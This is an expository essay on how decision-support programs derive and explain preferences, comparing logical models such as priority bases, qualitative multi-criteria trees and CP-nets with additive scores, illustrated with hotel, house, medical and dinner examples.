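# Logical models and black-box scores in decision support: deriving, explaining and revising preferences

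## Preferences, scores and logical models in decision support

A decision-support system is a computer program that compares options, or recommends one, for a person who makes the final decision. Medical researchers began building such programs in the 1960s. Fox and Krause (1992), in *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, give a clinical example. A young man, Fred Smith, has stomach pain after meals and has lost weight. In general, these symptoms suggest gastric cancer or a gastric ulcer, but his age counts against both and suggests a third possibility, a duodenal ulcer. His normal appetite also counts against cancer. An endoscopy then finds nothing, and the conclusion is that he has no organic disease and needs only antacids.

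Shopping and travel sites give the same kind of help with lower stakes. Ouerdane (2026), in *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, uses a choice among four hotels:

| Hotel | Comfort | Restaurant | Commute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 stars | no | 35 min | $120 |
| B | 4 stars | yes | 50 min | $160 |
| C | 2 stars | yes | 20 min | $50 |
| D | 2 stars | no | 30 min | $40 |

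Each column is a criterion, one respect in which a traveller compares the hotels. No hotel is at least as good as another in every column, so any program that ranks them has to determine which criteria matter more. A scoring model gives each hotel a number and ranks the hotels by it. A logical model uses stated rules of inference to derive the ranking from stated reasons, facts and priorities (for example, that cost matters more than comfort).

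The person who makes the final decision also has to judge whether to follow the advice, and the law has begun to address whether she can. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains which programs for clinicians are not regulated as medical devices. One of the legal criteria for this exemption, reproduced in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

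### Preference relations and utility functions

The basic notion in preference theory is weak preference. A person weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when she takes A to be at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold. If neither holds, the two are incomparable for her.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, since in both cases the person has no favourite. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014), in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, treat them as separate relations. A small improvement to one option shows the difference. If a traveller is indifferent between hotels A and D, taking five dollars off the price of D should be enough to make her choose D. If she cannot compare a comfortable hotel with a cheap one, a five-dollar discount will probably not decide the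 choice. A program that records her hesitation as a tie therefore records a judgement she never made. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2012) describe a preference framework as a tool with three possible answers for any two outcomes: one is strictly better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable.

A preference relation is complete when, for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. It is transitive when A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less.

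Completeness is harder to defend. A person may lack a preference because she has not thought enough, and reflection would lead her to one definite preference. In other cases, she could settle the matter in several ways. The options' advantages may also be impossible to compare on a common basis, as in the encyclopedia's example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires complete preferences.

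A utility function u represents a preference relation if u(A) ≥ u(B) holds exactly when A ≽ B does. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), on a finite set of options such a function exists exactly when the relation is complete and transitive. To construct one from such a relation, let the utility of each option be the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, transitivity makes A at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no lower than B's. If A ≽ B fails, completeness gives B ≽ A, and B's count is strictly higher because it includes B and A's does not. Conversely, any two numbers are comparable and "at least as large as" is transitive, so any relation that has a utility function must be complete and transitive.

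Anyone can convert a logical model's ranking into scores if the set of options is finite and the ranking is complete and transitive. Logical and scoring models differ in how they reach a ranking, so the presence of numbers does little to show which kind of model was used.

But the restriction to finite sets matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* describes a lexicographic preference over bundles of two goods, in which more of good 1 is always better and good 2 counts only when the amounts of good 1 are equal. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents this preference when the amounts vary continuously. Each amount of good 1 would need its own interval on the number line, and the line cannot contain that many non-overlapping intervals. This problem does not arise for a finite set of options, such as the four hotels.

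### The additive score and two complaints about black boxes

The best-known readable scoring model is the additive score,

U(a) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(a),

where uᵢ(a) is the value of option a on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Ouerdane applies it to two candidates, x and y, with grades in seven medical subjects whose weights run from 5 to 8. Multiplying each grade by its weight and adding up gives x 3,521 points and y 3,503. Candidate x is weaker in chemistry, diagnosis and epidemiology, which costs 184 points. Better grades in biology, forensic pathology and genetics bring in 202. The model is compensatory, meaning that enough gains on some criteria can outweigh a loss on any other.

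Adding up an option's scores on different criteria is legitimate only if its gain on one criterion does not depend on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a strong assumption. It fails, for example, for a traveller who cares about a hotel restaurant only when the hotel is far from town.

People who distrust scores often call them black boxes, a term that covers two complaints. One is that outsiders cannot tell how the model works, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. The other is that the workings are open but the numbers mean nothing to the user. Only the second applies to the additive score. Ouerdane credits it with "No black-box behavior", since every weight is explicit and an auditor can trace each contribution to the total. But a traveller can learn nothing from "0.7 on price" alone, because the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.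 The model also calculates a total for each hotel and then compares the totals, whereas people tend to compare the hotels side by side and argue about commute versus comfort.

A European case shows that the law treats a score's secrecy and its unintelligibility as separate complaints. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that pleads trade secrets must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side. The Court also held that merely communicating an algorithm does not satisfy the customer's right to an explanation, because it is not sufficiently concise and intelligible. It suggested that telling the customer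 how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different might be sufficient.

Unreadable workings and meaningless numbers are separate complaints about scores, and they need different remedies. Publishing the model or replacing it with a simpler formula addresses the first, so someone who worries only about hidden workings can use an additive score and doesn't need logic. The distinctive advantage claimed for a logical model is that it addresses the second, by replacing the numbers with reasons the user already understands.

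A logical model does not automatically provide a useful explanation. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access*, the European ruling also rejects a detailed step-by-step description of the automated process as an explanation, and a derivation of two hundred steps would presumably be rejected too. Fox and Krause noted much earlier that few people still believed a rule-based program could be made intelligible just by printing the rules it used. Users commonly also need the justification for the rules.

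### Preferences held for a reason

Some preferences have no underlying reason that a program could work from. In 1963, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished extrinsic preferences, which are held for a reason, from intrinsic ones, which are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) retells his example of a woman who prefers claret, a red wine, to hock, a white one. Her preference is extrinsic if she holds it because claret is better for her health, a reason that someone else could examine and perhaps correct. It is intrinsic if she simply likes the taste better.

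A logical model can derive extrinsic preferences, but it has to take intrinsic likings as given, based on what the user reports. This limitation matters less in decision support, where patients and doctors mostly want treatments for their effects, than it does for wine, music or the look of a hotel lobby, where most preferences may be intrinsic.

Liu (2008) begins *Changing for the Better* from two questions that von Wright and his many successors left aside: what reasons people have for their preferences, and how preferences change. Both are central to the case for logical models, since a user who can see the reason for a ranking may also want to change it.

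### What a medical system has to do

Fox and Krause, of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, set four requirements for an acceptable medical system. Robustness means the system recommends good decisions and its performance declines gracefully when conditions are not ideal. Flexibility means it can handle the several interacting decisions a clinician faces at once, such as which tests to order and whether a decision is necessary. Accountability means people can find out why a decision led to an error, and a skilled supervisor can step in. Soundness means the critical components rest on a well-developed and justified theory.

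Neither tradition of the time did well against this list. Statistical systems, which computed probabilities and utilities, had a sound theory behind them, and their performance declined gradually when data were poor or missing. But they were slow to build, because collecting the probabilities could take years, and they were inflexible. Their numbers were also "particularly obscure to practising clinicians", which undermined accountability. Expert systems, which apply if-then rules taken from specialists, were meant to reason intelligibly, but they could fail suddenly, perhaps with no visible sign, in a situation their rules did not cover. They also lacked any general theory of what a decision is. As a remedy, Fox and Krause proposed a program that constructs explicit arguments for and against each option.

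The requirements of accountability and flexibility favour explicit reasons, while in 1992 the numerical systems were strong on robustness and soundness. An advocate of logical models has to show that they are more accountable and flexible than numerical systems without losing too much robustness and soundness.

### The case for logical models

The case comes down to five premises:

1. People's preferences rest on reasons.
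2. Someone can write those reasons down in such a form that the preference follows from them.
3. The derivation explains the preference.
4. Editing a reason changes the preference in a known way.
5. The loss in precision (how finely the model separates options) and in calibration (how well its stated probabilities match observed frequencies) is bearable.

Some preferences plainly rest on reasons. Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Preference Based on Reasons*, give the example of installing a fire alarm out of concern for safety. The idea has a longer history in economics and philosophy. Dietrich and List, who build a formal theory of reason-based preference, cite Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 proposal that consumers want goods for their characteristics, and Philip Pettit's 1991 discussion of how preferences depend on the properties of the alternatives. Writing the reasons down takes more work,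 but logicians have devised several formats for it. One, the priority base, is a list of desired properties in order of importance.

The premise about explanation is ambiguous. If a program computes its ranking by a derivation, the derivation states what determined the output, so no separate, after-the-fact account is needed. This is a real advantage over a black box. But the premise is about the preference, and a person's preference may have had other causes. This matters less when the system explains one person's preferences to another. Visser and colleagues mention a system that holds an expert's preferences and has to explain its list of recommended options to a non-expert user. That user wants to know why the list looks as it does, which the derivation explains.

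Visser and colleagues also let a user explain a preference to the system, which then updates its model. This is why an editable model is attractive. If a patient says "I ranked surgery last because I live alone", the program can apply that reason to other treatments, which it could not do if the patient only corrected the ranking.

Fox and Krause argue directly for the last premise, saying that people have overstated the need for precision. They cite a comparison on patients with one of five gastrointestinal conditions, in which rules without probabilities reached about 70% diagnostic accuracy, roughly the same as a system that calculated with probabilities. But a doctor might want more from a program than an accurate diagnosis, and the result does not show that such rules could state reliable probabilities.

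### The case against

After introducing the fire alarm example, Osherson and Weinstein acknowledge a problem with it. A multitude of reasons for and against an action "combine subliminally to yield a decision". If that is how people decide, asking them for their reasons will produce an incomplete list at best. Some psychologists hold that people construct an overall preference when someone asks for it, under the influence of context and wording, and that the reasons they give are often rationalisations produced afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of food, where habit seems to explain much of what people prefer. Robert Nozick similarly argued that reasons do not come with fixed weights, and that deciding is partly a process of assigning them. On this view, a logical model can be valid and still derive a person's preference from considerations that did not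 influence her.

Someone with clear reasons may be unable to derive a ranking from them, even if she can order the options on each criterion separately. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining such orderings meets four seemingly plausible conditions and always produces a complete and transitive ranking. The theorem concerns methods that use only the orderings, not the size of the differences between options. A scoring model avoids this problem by using more information, while a logical model has to give up one of the conditions or accept an incomplete ranking.

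Opponents can add that nobody needs to ask for reasons, because choices reveal preferences. On the simplest definition, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she has chosen X when Y was available. A program can fit a score to thousands of recorded choices and pick up influences that the chooser would not think to mention, or would rather not. But choices can also mislead. The encyclopedia describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the basket but takes the apple when there is also an orange. A program that recorded only what she took would infer that her taste for apples changes. Her reason, that it is rude to take the last piece of fruit, explains both choices. Still, a program that recorded what else was in the basket could learn to predict her choices without learning about manners, and for many recommendations prediction is enough.

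The objection from risk is the hardest to answer. In the classical theory, which Fox and Krause quote from the statistician Dennis Lindley, a decision-maker assigns a probability to each uncertain event and a utility to each consequence, then chooses the option with the greatest expected utility. An ordering of the consequences is not enough for this calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first has outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and the second has outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers express only an order, 10 represents the top outcome just as well as 5. The averages are then 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better, although the person's ranking of the outcomes has not changed.

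The same problem arises in medicine. A doctor may know that a patient prefers full recovery to living with his symptoms, and living with them to death. She cannot tell from that ranking whether he should accept an operation that usually cures and occasionally kills. The standard way to find out, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask him about lotteries. If he is indifferent between living with his symptoms and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of recovery and a 1/4 chance of death, then his present life has utility 3/4 on a scale where death is 0 and recovery is 1. An operation with a 95% chance of success is then worth having, but one with a 70% chance is not. Clinicians may well find such numbers obscure, as Fox and Krause said, but a program that doesn't use them still needs some other way to distinguish between the two operations.

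## Deriving a preference from ranked reasons

Gambles are hard to rank without numbers, so we begin with choices that involve no risk. Suppose a buyer knows every relevant fact about each option. Can a program derive her preferences from her reasons?

Logicians usually derive preferences from reasons using a two-layer structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a standard approach. The lower layer contains the reasons, and the upper layer contains the preferences that follow from them by a fixed rule. The main versions differ in what the lower layer contains and in whether several lesser reasons can outweigh a greater one.

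### Priority bases and the lexicographic rule

One version comes from optimality theory in linguistics, where a grammar has a strictly ordered list of constraints. The correct form of an expression is the candidate that best satisfies the earlier constraints, even if it breaks later ones. De Jongh and Liu applied this idea to conscious choices in *Optimality, Belief and Preference* (2006) and developed it further in *Preference, priorities and belief* (2009).

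In their priority bases the order is strict, so no two properties are equally important:

C₁ ≫ C₂ ≫ … ≫ Cₙ

Each option either has or lacks each property. To compare two options, start at the top and go down to the first property that one option has and the other lacks. The option that has it is better, whatever comes further down. If no property separates the two options, they tie. This is the lexicographic rule, which works the way a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. The formal definition builds it up in stages:

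Pref₁(x, y) = C₁(x) ∧ ¬C₁(y)

Prefₖ₊₁(x, y) = Prefₖ(x, y) ∨ (Eqₖ(x, y) ∧ Cₖ₊₁(x) ∧ ¬Cₖ₊₁(y))

Here Eqₖ(x, y) means that x and y agree on the first k properties. So x beats y at stage k+1 if it already beat y at stage k, or if Eqₖ(x, y) holds and only x has the next property.

De Jongh and Liu give the example of Alice, who is buying a house and cares about cost, quality and neighbourhood, strictly in that order. The cost is good if it is within her budget and bad otherwise. They compare two houses, d1 and d2, and use a third, d3, to show how strongly the top priority affects her preference.

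| House | Low cost | Good quality | Good neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | yes | no | yes |
| d2 | yes | no | no |
| d3 | no | yes | yes |

Houses d1 and d2 are equal on cost and quality, but d1 is better on neighbourhood, so it ranks above d2. House d3 is worse than both on cost, which makes the ranking d1, d2, d3. House d2 ranks above d3 even though it has only one of the three properties and d3 has two.

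The ranking depends on both the list of priorities and the rule for applying it. Liu's *Changing for the Better* also describes a "best-out" rule, under which Alice stops reading the list at the first property that both houses lack. She therefore never reaches the neighbourhood, and d1 and d2 tie. A program that asks Alice for her priorities also needs to ask for her rule, because two people with the same list can rank the same two houses differently.

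### Weights that agree with the list, and weights that don't

An additive score can also produce Alice's ranking. With weights of 4 for cost, 2 for quality and 1 for neighbourhood, d1 gets 5 points, d2 gets 4 and d3 gets 3. The order matches because each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights, so less important properties can't make up for the lack of a more important one. This works for any number of yes-or-no properties if each weight is double the next.

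With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the totals are 5, 3 and 4, and d3 moves above d2. Cost is still the most important single property, but quality and neighbourhood together now outweigh it.

A buyer with the list neighbourhood ≫ cost ≫ quality would also rank the houses d1, d3, d2, so these three houses alone do not show that a priority base cannot express the weighted preference. Adding two more houses, one with good quality only and one with a good neighbourhood only, shows that it cannot. Under the weights 3, 2 and 2, d2 beats both of them but loses to d3. A priority base that ranks d2 above both must put cost above quality and above neighbourhood, but then d2 also beats d3, so no ordering of the three properties gives all three results.

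Many buyers presumably do make this kind of trade-off. A house slightly over budget but better in every other way is the one they would take. Liu's thesis softens the problem by dividing properties into grades. Alice could split cost into very low, low and medium, and quality into two levels, and then mix them:

very low cost ≫ low cost ≫ top quality ≫ medium cost ≫ fair quality ≫ …

Top quality now outweighs the difference between a medium and a high price, though still not a low price. But each reason continues to override all those below it, and every added grade makes the list longer.

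### Trees of criteria

Another solution is to let some criteria count equally. Visser, Aydoğan and colleagues, in *A Framework for Qualitative Multi-Criteria Preferences*, introduced Qualitative Preference Systems, which combine criteria in a tree. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker, in *An Argumentation Framework for Qualitative Multi-Criteria Preferences*, define three kinds of criterion:

- A simple criterion compares options on one variable, such as price.
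- A counting criterion (their term is "cardinality criterion") treats its subcriteria as equally important. Option x is at least as good as y if the subcriteria on which x is strictly better are at least as numerous as those on which x is not at least as good.
- A lexicographic criterion orders its subcriteria by priority. Option x is at least as good as y if every subcriterion on which x falls short has a higher-priority subcriterion on which x is strictly better.

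A program can nest counting and lexicographic criteria to any depth, because a subcriterion can be of either type. In one example, Anne is planning a holiday with a friend. She cares most about going somewhere new, and then equally about having sunshine and having someone in the party who speaks the language. At the top of her tree is a lexicographic criterion that ranks "somewhere new" first and a counting criterion for the other two second.

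Alice's trade-off also fits into such a tree, with a counting criterion for cost, quality and neighbourhood first and cost as the tie-breaker. Houses d1 and d3 have two good properties each and d2 has one, so d2 comes last, and cost puts d1 above d3. This tree ranks every possible combination of the three properties in the same order as the weights 3, 2 and 2, but without numerical weights. Alice could check it by asking herself whether she wants as many good properties as possible, with cost settling ties.

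Counting can also produce a cycle like the stamp collector's when criteria have more than two levels. Suppose three holidays differ in weather, food and price. The first has the best weather, middling food and the worst price. The second has middling weather, the worst food and the best price. The third has the worst weather, the best food and a middling price. The first beats the second on weather and food, the second beats the third on weather and price, and the third beats the first on food and price. This cannot happen with yes-or-no criteria, where the method amounts to comparing how many criteria each option meets.

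### One weighing relation, changing reasons

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, start from a more general lower layer. They rank combinations of properties instead of single ones, and they allow a person's reasons to vary with the situation. At any moment only some properties are salient, meaning that they motivate her. Call the set of these M. Her preferences depend on M and on one stable weighing relation, ≥, between combinations of properties. She weakly prefers x to y exactly when

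{P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}.

Someone choosing a cake might have the weighing relation {sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }. When both properties are salient, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet cake, even though her weighing relation hasn't changed.

Two axioms characterise people of this kind. First, a person is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. Second, if more properties become salient but neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two stays the same. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, illustrate the second axiom with a person who starts to care whether dinner includes Bordeaux. Her preference between two dinners without wine should not change. Their theorem assumes that the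 overlap of any two possible sets of salient properties is also a possible set. Under this assumption, a person's preferences across all her states satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates them.

The main step in the proof shows that the weighing relation never has to rank the same two combinations in opposite ways. Suppose combinations S and T occur twice, once as the salient properties of x and y in state M, and once as those of x′ and y′ in state M′. Both combinations then lie inside the overlap of M and M′. If the person's salient properties shrink from M to the overlap, the properties that drop out belong to neither x nor y, so by the second axiom her preference between x and y stays the same. The same holds for x′ and y′ when her salient properties shrink from M′ to the overlap. In the overlap state, x and x′ have the same salient properties, so they are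 equally good by the first axiom, and so are y and y′. She therefore prefers x to y in M exactly when she prefers x′ to y′ in M′.

Priority bases and additive scores are both special cases of this theory. A priority base has a lexicographic weighing relation and a single state in which every property is salient. As an example of an additive score, Dietrich and List describe a citizen who gives a weight of 2 to health care being available to everyone and 1 to its being cheap for her. Basing preferences on reasons therefore does not by itself favour logical models over scoring models, since a readable score can also be based on reasons.

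The general theory can also handle properties that interact, such as a hotel restaurant that matters only when the hotel is far from town. But it requires much more information. With ten yes-or-no properties, a priority base needs a ranking of ten items, while a weighing relation may need a ranking of 1,024 combinations.

The weighing relation can also contain a cycle that doesn't appear in any actual preference. Dietrich and List describe a market with three cars: one fast and big, one fast and environmentally friendly, and one big and environmentally friendly. When each property is considered alone, a buyer may weigh speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed, and still rank the three cars consistently in every state. The cycle would appear in the buyer's preferences only if cars with only one of these properties were on sale. Reasons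 that a program has learned from a narrow range of options may therefore fail to give a consistent ranking when the range widens.

### A separate scale for each reason

Osherson and Weinstein give each reason its own numerical utility scale. A person deciding whether to buy a fire alarm imagines her home with the alarm and otherwise unchanged, and compares it with her home as it is. If p stands for "I buy a fire alarm" and scale 1 measures safety, then p ≻₁ ¬p is true because the home with the alarm is safer. If scale 2 measures her finances and she is short of money, then ¬p ≻₂ p is true. In general, p ≽₁ q is true when the situation she imagines for p has at least as much utility on scale 1 as the one she imagines for q.

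A further scale covers safety and finances together, and the sentence p ≻₁,₂ ¬p compares the two homes on that scale. Osherson and Weinstein leave open how to construct the scale. Suppose the home with the alarm scores 8 for safety and 3 for finances, and the home without it scores 4 and 5. Averaging gives 5.5 against 4.5, so she should buy the alarm. Taking the lower of the two scores gives 3 against 4, so she should not. She can state both reasons precisely in the logic, but they do not determine an overall preference until she chooses how to combine them. De Jongh and Liu's rule combines reasons by a strict order of importance, which somebody also has to choose.

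The separate scales make it possible to reason about reasons. For instance, a sentence in this logic can express that it would be good for someone's finances if a low-powered car were the safer choice, since such cars are cheaper. The scales also measure expected utility, which already includes the probability that the alarm works, so Osherson and Weinstein deal with risk through the numbers that underlie the logic.

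### When facts are missing

Buyers rarely know everything about every house. De Jongh and Liu therefore replace "x has the property" with "the buyer believes that x has the property", which can be done in several ways. Suppose three buyers with Alice's priorities read that d1 is within budget but find no price for d2.

Alice counts a property only if she believes the house has it. She believes d1 is affordable and has no such belief about d2, so she prefers d1 at once, and nothing she hears about quality or neighbourhood will change her mind. For Bob, a property decides between two houses only if he believes that one has it and the other lacks it, so he has no preference until he learns the price of d2. Carol prefers d1 only if it would rank above d2 whatever the missing facts turned out to be. At first she does not prefer d1, because d2 might be affordable and of good quality. If she then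 hears that d1 is of good quality and d2 has neither good quality nor a good neighbourhood, she prefers d1, because d2 is either too expensive and ranks lower on cost, or affordable and ranks lower on quality.

Only Alice's method always gives a complete ranking, but a house can lose because the agent forgot to list the price. Bob's method is slower but would let a program identify which fact to look up, and Carol's gives an answer only when the missing facts could not change it. None of the three accounts for how likely d2 is to be affordable, which might be what a buyer most wants to know.

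Visser and colleagues fill gaps with background knowledge instead. In a second version of Anne's holiday example, she knows only where she would go and with whom. The program is given the facts that Barcelona is in Spain, that people there speak Spanish and that her friend Juan does too, so it infers that on a trip there with Juan, someone would speak the language. It also assumes that Mediterranean countries are sunny unless it has evidence otherwise. Anne has been to Barcelona but not to Rome, and her other friend, Mario, speaks Italian. Her ranking is then Rome with Mario first, followed by Rome with Juan, Barcelona with Juan and Barcelona with Mario.

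Under one of its rules, the program concludes that nobody speaks the language if it cannot show that someone does. This is harmless when planning a holiday, but in a hospital, a similar rule could lead a program to conclude that a patient has no allergy because none is recorded. The person who writes the rules has to decide, for each property, what the program should conclude when information is missing.

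### How much does a derivation prove?

Many preferences can be derived from reasons, but this is weak evidence that preferences follow from reasons. This is because, according to De Jongh and Liu's representation theorem, the general principles that hold for all preferences derived from priority bases are exactly those that follow from completeness and transitivity.

The proof works by inventing a property for each option in a ranking of a finite set. Only the first option, d1, has property P₁, only the second, d2, has P₂, and so on. The priority base P₁ ≫ P₂ ≫ … ≫ Pₙ then gives back the ranking. Tied options can share a property. So a priority base exists for every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set, which is also the condition for a utility function to exist. Even if a buyer had ranked the houses by drawing lots, a logician could derive her ranking from priorities such as "is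 4 Mill Lane" ≫ "is 12 Park Road".

Liu points out that banning invented properties and allowing only cost, quality and neighbourhood is not enough if the program can combine them. "Expensive, good quality and good neighbourhood" fits only d3, and the other two houses also have unique descriptions. The program can therefore produce any ranking of the houses by putting their descriptions in the same order. New properties are needed only when two options have the same description.

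The premise rules out most rankings of houses if the program must use the three properties singly and having each one is always better. Three yes-or-no properties allow eight kinds of house, and there are 40,320 ways to rank them without ties. Priority bases that list all three properties give 6 of these rankings. Additive scores with positive weights give 12, the same 6 plus another 6 in which the two lesser properties together outweigh the greatest. If Alice says that she goes by cost, then quality, then neighbourhood, a few more choices could refute her claim. How often such short lists match people's actual choices is an empirical question.

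Dietrich and List face a similar objection, that a theory in which a person's reasons can change could explain anything. They reply that even one definite assumption makes the theory testable. For example, if at most three properties are salient at once, a person can sort options into at most eight levels of preference in any one state.

Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample to their second axiom. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. When he starts to care whether dinner includes Bordeaux, his preference reverses, even though neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List answer that the sophistication of the food must have become salient to him at the same time. That may be true, but without an independent way to find out what is salient, a supporter could use the same answer to dismiss any counterexample.

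In *Dietrich and List on reasons* (2023), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a person who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a model whose only salient property is the colour of the cup predicts her preference perfectly, though colour is no reason for it. Dietrich and List's theory could define salient properties as those that are the person's reasons, but then it would assume reasons without explaining what they are. In practice, varying the options can distinguish the colour model from one based on taste, because someone who likes the taste of coffee will still choose it in a blue cup. A program that has seen coffee only in red cups cannot tell the two models apart, however well its derivation works.

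Schwarz also separates two kinds of reason that are easily confused in a priority base. Staying dry is something a person values. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella only because it makes the umbrella useful for staying dry. Rain should therefore not be ranked among the desirable properties, and a logical model needs factual rules as well as priorities. Anne's program has both. Her wish that someone speak the language is a priority, and Juan's Spanish is a fact that helps to satisfy it.

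### What justifies the priorities?

A priority base derives Alice's preferences between houses from an order of importance among properties. In *The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, the philosopher Adrian Piper objects that this order looks like another preference, one that has not been derived. The rule requires the properties to be in a strict linear order already, so on Piper's view the problem of ordering returns at the level of the properties. Piper also doubts that cost and quality belong in the derivation for d1 and d2, since the two houses do not differ in either. This second objection is weaker, because Alice's list has to serve for other houses too, and cost becomes decisive as soon as d3 is on the market.

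The first complaint is correct up to a point. Alice may be able to say why cost comes first. In de Jongh and Liu's sequel to the example, she wins a large sum in a lottery and puts quality first instead, which suggests that she had ranked cost first because she had little money. But to derive the old order from her lack of money, a program would also need the information that she minded debt more than a leaking roof, which is itself a priority. Visser and colleagues suggest extending their system to infer priorities as well as facts, but the extended system would still need some priorities as input.

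A derivation can still be useful even if its starting point is not itself derived. An order of ten properties settles the comparison between any two of 1,024 kinds of house, so Alice has to endorse only one short list instead of hundreds of thousands of comparisons. In practice, the regress also stops where the user has no further doubts. If Alice accepts that cost comes first, she can use the ranking without a proof of it.

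Disagreements about priorities are harder to resolve. Dietrich and List distinguish disagreements about which properties matter from those about how to weigh them. People can discuss the first kind by asking which considerations are good reasons. Dietrich and List leave open whether discussion can change how somebody weighs reasons, although they note that moral philosophers often argue about how to weigh them. A couple may agree on all the facts and relevant properties of a house, yet only one of them may put the neighbourhood first. The program can show them this difference, but it can't determine who is right.

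### Reasons invented after the choice

Dietrich and List describe rationalisation using two kinds of reason. A motivating reason actually affects a person's preference, while a normative reason bears on what she ought to prefer. Somebody who rationalises after the fact pretends that good normative reasons motivated her when something else did. In their example, a policy maker supports invading an oil-producing country to secure cheap oil. This motive explains his preference but does not justify it. If he later defended the invasion on humanitarian grounds, the new reasons might lead to the same preference by a valid derivation.

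The representation theorem makes the worry worse, because any consistent ranking that someone wants to defend can be derived from some set of priorities. Osherson and Weinstein's logic does not resolve the worry either, since they acknowledge that it applies equally to the reasons that come to mind and to the reasons that govern the choice.

A patient who writes down her priorities before she sees the treatments cannot be tailoring those priorities to justify a favourite treatment, though she may still be wrong about what she cares about. If her later choices repeatedly conflict with the list, she should reconsider either the list or the choices.

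For some purposes, a list of reasons can be useful even if they were not the original ones. Dietrich and List allow that a person can deliberate about which reasons ought to count and so influence which ones come to motivate her. A patient might discover that she had been leaning towards a treatment because a neighbour had it, decide that this is a poor reason, and put independence at home at the top of her list. The new list is false as an account of her earlier leaning, but it may be a better basis for her decision than the true one.

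## Deriving a preference from "all else being equal" statements

A priority base requires the user to rank her reasons. Talking about one feature at a time is often easier, as in "I prefer red wine to white, other things being equal". Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus preference, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, quote an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant only that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price.

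### All else equal, or all else normal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who prefers red wine to white, all else being equal, but not if the red wine is poisonous and the white is not. There are two explanations of why his general preference is compatible with this exception.

On the equality reading, a person's statement that he prefers red wine to white compares only situations that are alike in every other respect. A poisoned red and a safe white differ in more than colour, so the statement does not apply to them. It does apply when both wines are poisoned, and then it commits him to preferring the poisoned red, though he probably has no view on that. On the normality reading, he is talking only about normal circumstances, in which nobody poisons the wine. This avoids committing him to a preference between poisoned wines, but somebody has to determine which circumstances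 are normal.

The equality reading requires a set of statements, Γ, that specifies what must stay equal. Two situations are equal relative to Γ if exactly the same members of Γ are true in both, and a ceteris paribus preference compares only such situations. If Γ contains "the red wine is poisoned", the man's preference does not favour a poisoned red over a safe white. If Γ leaves poison out, a program will treat the two wines as differing only in colour and recommend the poisoned one.

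### A dinner with three variables

The equality reading suits programs, which already have a fixed list of variables to hold constant. Boutilier and colleagues use it in their CP-nets (conditional preference networks). A CP-net has one variable for each feature of the options. An arrow runs from a parent variable to a child variable if the user's preference about the child depends on the parent's value. Each variable has a conditional preference table, which orders its values for every combination of its parents' values.

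In one example, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. His choice of soup depends on the main course because he does not want two fish courses, and his choice of wine depends on the soup.

| Variable | Parent | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | always | meat ≻ fish |
| Soup | main course | meat | fish soup ≻ vegetable soup |
| Soup | main course | fish | vegetable soup ≻ fish soup |
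| Wine | soup | fish soup | white ≻ red |
| Wine | soup | vegetable soup | red ≻ white |

These five rows replace a ranking of eight meals. The reduction is greater for larger nets. For example, a net of ten two-valued variables with at most two parents each needs at most 40 rows, while a full ranking would have to order 1,024 combinations.

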